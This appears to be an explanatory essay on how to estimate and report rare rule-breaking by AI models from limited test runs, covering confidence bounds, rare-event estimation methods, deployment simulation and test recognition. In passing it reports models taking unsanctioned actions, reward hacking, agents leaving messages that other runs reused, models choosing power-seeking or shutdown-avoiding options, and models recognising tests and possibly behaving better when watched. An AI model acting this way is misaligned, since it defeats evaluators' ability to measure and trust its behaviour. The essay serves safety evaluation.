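Runs of the same model use the same weights, so 43 runs of Mythos 5 are more like 43 decisions by one person than like decisions by 43 people. More runs would give a better estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves on that challenge, but little information about the next model. If someone trains one model to find out what a training method usually produces, they have a sample of one, however many times they run the model.

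People remember what they did in earlier rounds and may become bolder or feel guilty, so a person's apparent type may change with experience. A new run of an AI model normally starts without any memory of earlier runs, although researchers provided it in the Wordle experiment. A stable cheat rate across separate runs therefore reflects the model's weights and instructions.

Separate runs can affect one another if agents have a way to communicate. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused material it had left. Harmon's method for estimating people's cheat rates requires that participants do not influence one another, a condition these runs did not meet.

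Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for its rate under those conditions would be roughly 11 to 35 per cent. If one of those nine runs led to several of the others, the interval should be wider. The rate might also be lower for an agent working alone and higher for a large group whose members can find each other's messages.

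A dishonest participant can take only the money available to one participant, but a developer can give copies of one model to millions of customers. Suppose that one in five runs of a training method produces a model that hacks. If the developer trains one model and releases it, there is a one in five chance that every customer will receive a model that hacks.

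## Estimating rare rule-breaking by AI systems from a limited number of tests

A developer who wants to catch such a model before release can run only a limited number of tests. If none of them produces a violation, the model may never break the rules, or it may break them too rarely for that many tests to show it.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model breaks the rules with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 runs, this probability is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. If 1,000 runs produce no violations, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is therefore about 0.3 per cent.

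For other numbers of runs *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

A thousand test runs without a violation are compatible with a rate of up to 3,000 violations per million uses. Lowering that upper bound to one per million would take about three million test runs without a violation.

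The calculation is different if the 1,000 runs cover only 20 tasks, with 50 runs of each, and the model always cheats on certain tasks and never on others. Repeating a task then adds no information, so the developer has only 20 independent observations. The exact upper bound on the share of tasks on which the model cheats is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. A model that always cheats on one task in ten would pass all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, and could cheat 100,000 times in a million uses.

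If the rare case is a differently trained model, all 1,000 runs count as one observation.

| What varies | Independent observations | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Individual runs | 1,000 runs | 0.3% of runs |
| Tasks | 20 tasks | 14% of tasks |
| Trained models | 1 model | 95% of models |

Ten clean models trained from different random seeds would lower the last figure to 26 per cent.

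The tasks must also resemble the ones customers will bring. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that people who use the same model differently can have different chances of encountering a failure. Twenty programming tasks completed without rule-breaking are poor evidence of how a system will behave for a customer who needs help with accounts.

With a budget of 1,000 runs, a developer would learn most about the overall rate of violations by running 1,000 different tasks once each. The bound would then be 0.3 per cent whether violations depended on the task or on chance. To find out whether the model would repeat a violation, the developer would need to rerun any task that produced one.

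### Searching for inputs that trigger rare behaviour

Three million runs are often too expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur at its natural rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the general problem as estimating how likely a model is to produce a specified kind of output when given random inputs. If that probability is far below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* inputs will almost always produce no such outputs, whether the true figure is one in ten billion or far smaller.

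One solution is importance sampling, in which researchers make the rare event common in their tests and then correct for the change. Suppose a model cheats when, and only when, a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one in a million ordinary prompts. If researchers put the phrase in half of their test prompts, the model will cheat in about half of the runs. The phrase is 500,000 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, so they divide the observed rate by 500,000 and estimate that the model cheats on about one in a million ordinary prompts.

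Researchers have to find the phrase first. Wu and Hilton automated this search by using the model's internals to calculate how changing each part of the input would affect the output. If the search misses a second phrase that also triggers cheating, the estimate will probably be too low.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which does not need an example of the rare output. It uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The better of their two versions splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real cases can yield some four billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

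Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three very small language models. The "rare behaviour" was producing a particular next token (a word or fragment of text). The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which they knew from running over four billion random inputs. Each method estimated these probabilities from about 65,000 runs of the model. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

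These experiments studied something much simpler than an agent that tampers with its tests. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens, and the behaviour was producing a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long sequences of text or actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a new method that searches through activations instead of text, but they too tested it only on small models. It often did better than the older activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older method could do better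 when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the unwanted behaviour. This is equivalent to a person's cheat rate. Comparing these probabilities across prompts shows whether a low average comes from a small risk on every prompt or a large risk on a few.

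Their method uses the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in a test. It assumes that −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with log *n*, where *p* is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Researchers fit the line to those ten prompts and extend it to larger values of *n*. In a made-up example, a test of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows below, and the line supplies the others:

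| How unusual the prompt is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1% (10⁻²) | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 10% (10⁻¹) | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 32% (10^−0.5) | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

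For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When the model's probability of choosing such an option was at most 50% on every test prompt, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. Choosing these options is closer to rule-breaking than producing a fixed sentence, but the model was only answering multiple-choice questions.

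The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that the riskiest prompts in a small sample are on the same curve as the riskiest in a large one. It would fail for some mixtures. For example, a model might always cheat on the one prompt in 50,000 that lets it edit its own score, and never cheat otherwise. A sample of 1,000 prompts would have only a 2 per cent chance of including such a prompt, and the model's behaviour on the other prompts would not reveal the risk.

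### Cheaper estimates and tests without access to the model's weights

Directly measuring how often a prompt elicits a harmful answer can take thousands of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced that number with importance sampling. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for how much more likely the altered model was to give each answer. Their estimates matched those from repeated sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer runs.

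They also showed how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once. Most of its answers to those requests may still have been safe, since one harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to be counted.

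Rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand in the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe.

Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70 per cent, with good results. But they split one collection at random, so the two sets were alike. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on fairly small models answering single questions.

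*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only to send prompts and read the answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts reach a first level of severity, a tenth of those reach a second, and a tenth of those reach a third, the third level has a probability of one in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to the worst ones so far, rather than waiting for extreme cases to appear by chance.

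Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. They tested for extremely long answers and, in the ten models with public weights, endless repetition. The method needs behaviours that come in degrees, as both of these do. It might not work for cheating that a model either does or doesn't do, because there would be no way to score a prompt as close to producing it. The researchers also warn against treating their probabilities as rates in ordinary use, because the prompts were artificial.

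### Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. They took the beginnings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

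When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the replayed conversations had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54 per cent of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of reward hacking they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which are hard to avoid when a model uses tools. The study's main forecasts excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they are weak evidence about cheating on long programming tasks.

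Even with this much data, Williams and colleagues expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of replies. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure as the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour after 100,000 replies with none.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. A model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), the best score was 83 per cent overall and 95 per cent on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

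Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. There is some evidence that they do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models studied. A model could therefore process the two differently without mentioning it.

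Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

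People lie less when an experimenter can check, and a model might similarly behave better in a test. It might also behave worse, if it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The first possibility makes a clean record weaker evidence. If a model recognised 90 per cent of tests and never cheated in those, only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs would be evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its cheating rate would rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

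Replaying real conversations seems to reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models treated replayed conversations as tests far less often than they did traditional evaluations, and about as often as real use.

### When an average rate is enough

Many violations are harmless, and a developer who pursues every rare one may waste effort that would do more good elsewhere. Jones and colleagues note that searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour can find cases too rare ever to arise in practice. Worst cases are also a poor basis for comparing models, because the worst of 10,000 runs will usually be worse than the worst of 100, so a developer who tested more thoroughly would seem to have a worse model. Average rates do not have this bias, and the replayed conversations show that developers can use them to predict whether misbehaviour will become more or less common.

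An average is misleading if it gives every violation the same weight. Suppose model A breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs, causing $1 of damage each time, while model B does so in 0.01 per cent of runs, causing $10,000 of damage each time. Over a million runs, A would cause $10,000 of damage, while B would cause $1 million despite its lower violation rate.

Recording severity solves this only if the tests find the violations. A thousand runs of B would contain no violations about 90 per cent of the time, and its average damage would then appear to be zero. The 3/*n* bound would still allow up to 3,000 violations in a million uses, which at $10,000 each would cost $30 million. Averages weighted by severity therefore work well for frequent violations, but a low average is not a reason to dismiss rare ones that could do serious damage.

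### What evaluators should publish

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups of related questions and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average. Counting related questions as a group instead of as separate observations can more than triple the standard error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, most published evaluations of language models include no measure of uncertainty.

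For rule-breaking, evaluators should also show how violations are distributed over runs and tasks. In a made-up example, two models each complete 20 tasks 50 times and commit ten violations:

| | All ten violations on one task | One violation on each of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Tasks with any violation | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Highest rate on any task | 20% | 2% |
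| Standard error, counting every run separately | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Standard error, grouping runs by task | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |

Even the larger standard error is only a rough guide, because 20 tasks are too few for the usual formulas. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Evaluators should report the numbers of independent runs, tasks and trained models separately, so that readers can calculate the bound for any of these. They should also rate the severity of each violation, describe the worst ones, and state how many runs they searched to find them. If they measured how often the model recognised that it was being tested, they should publish that too, because it affects how far a finding of no violations applies to real use.
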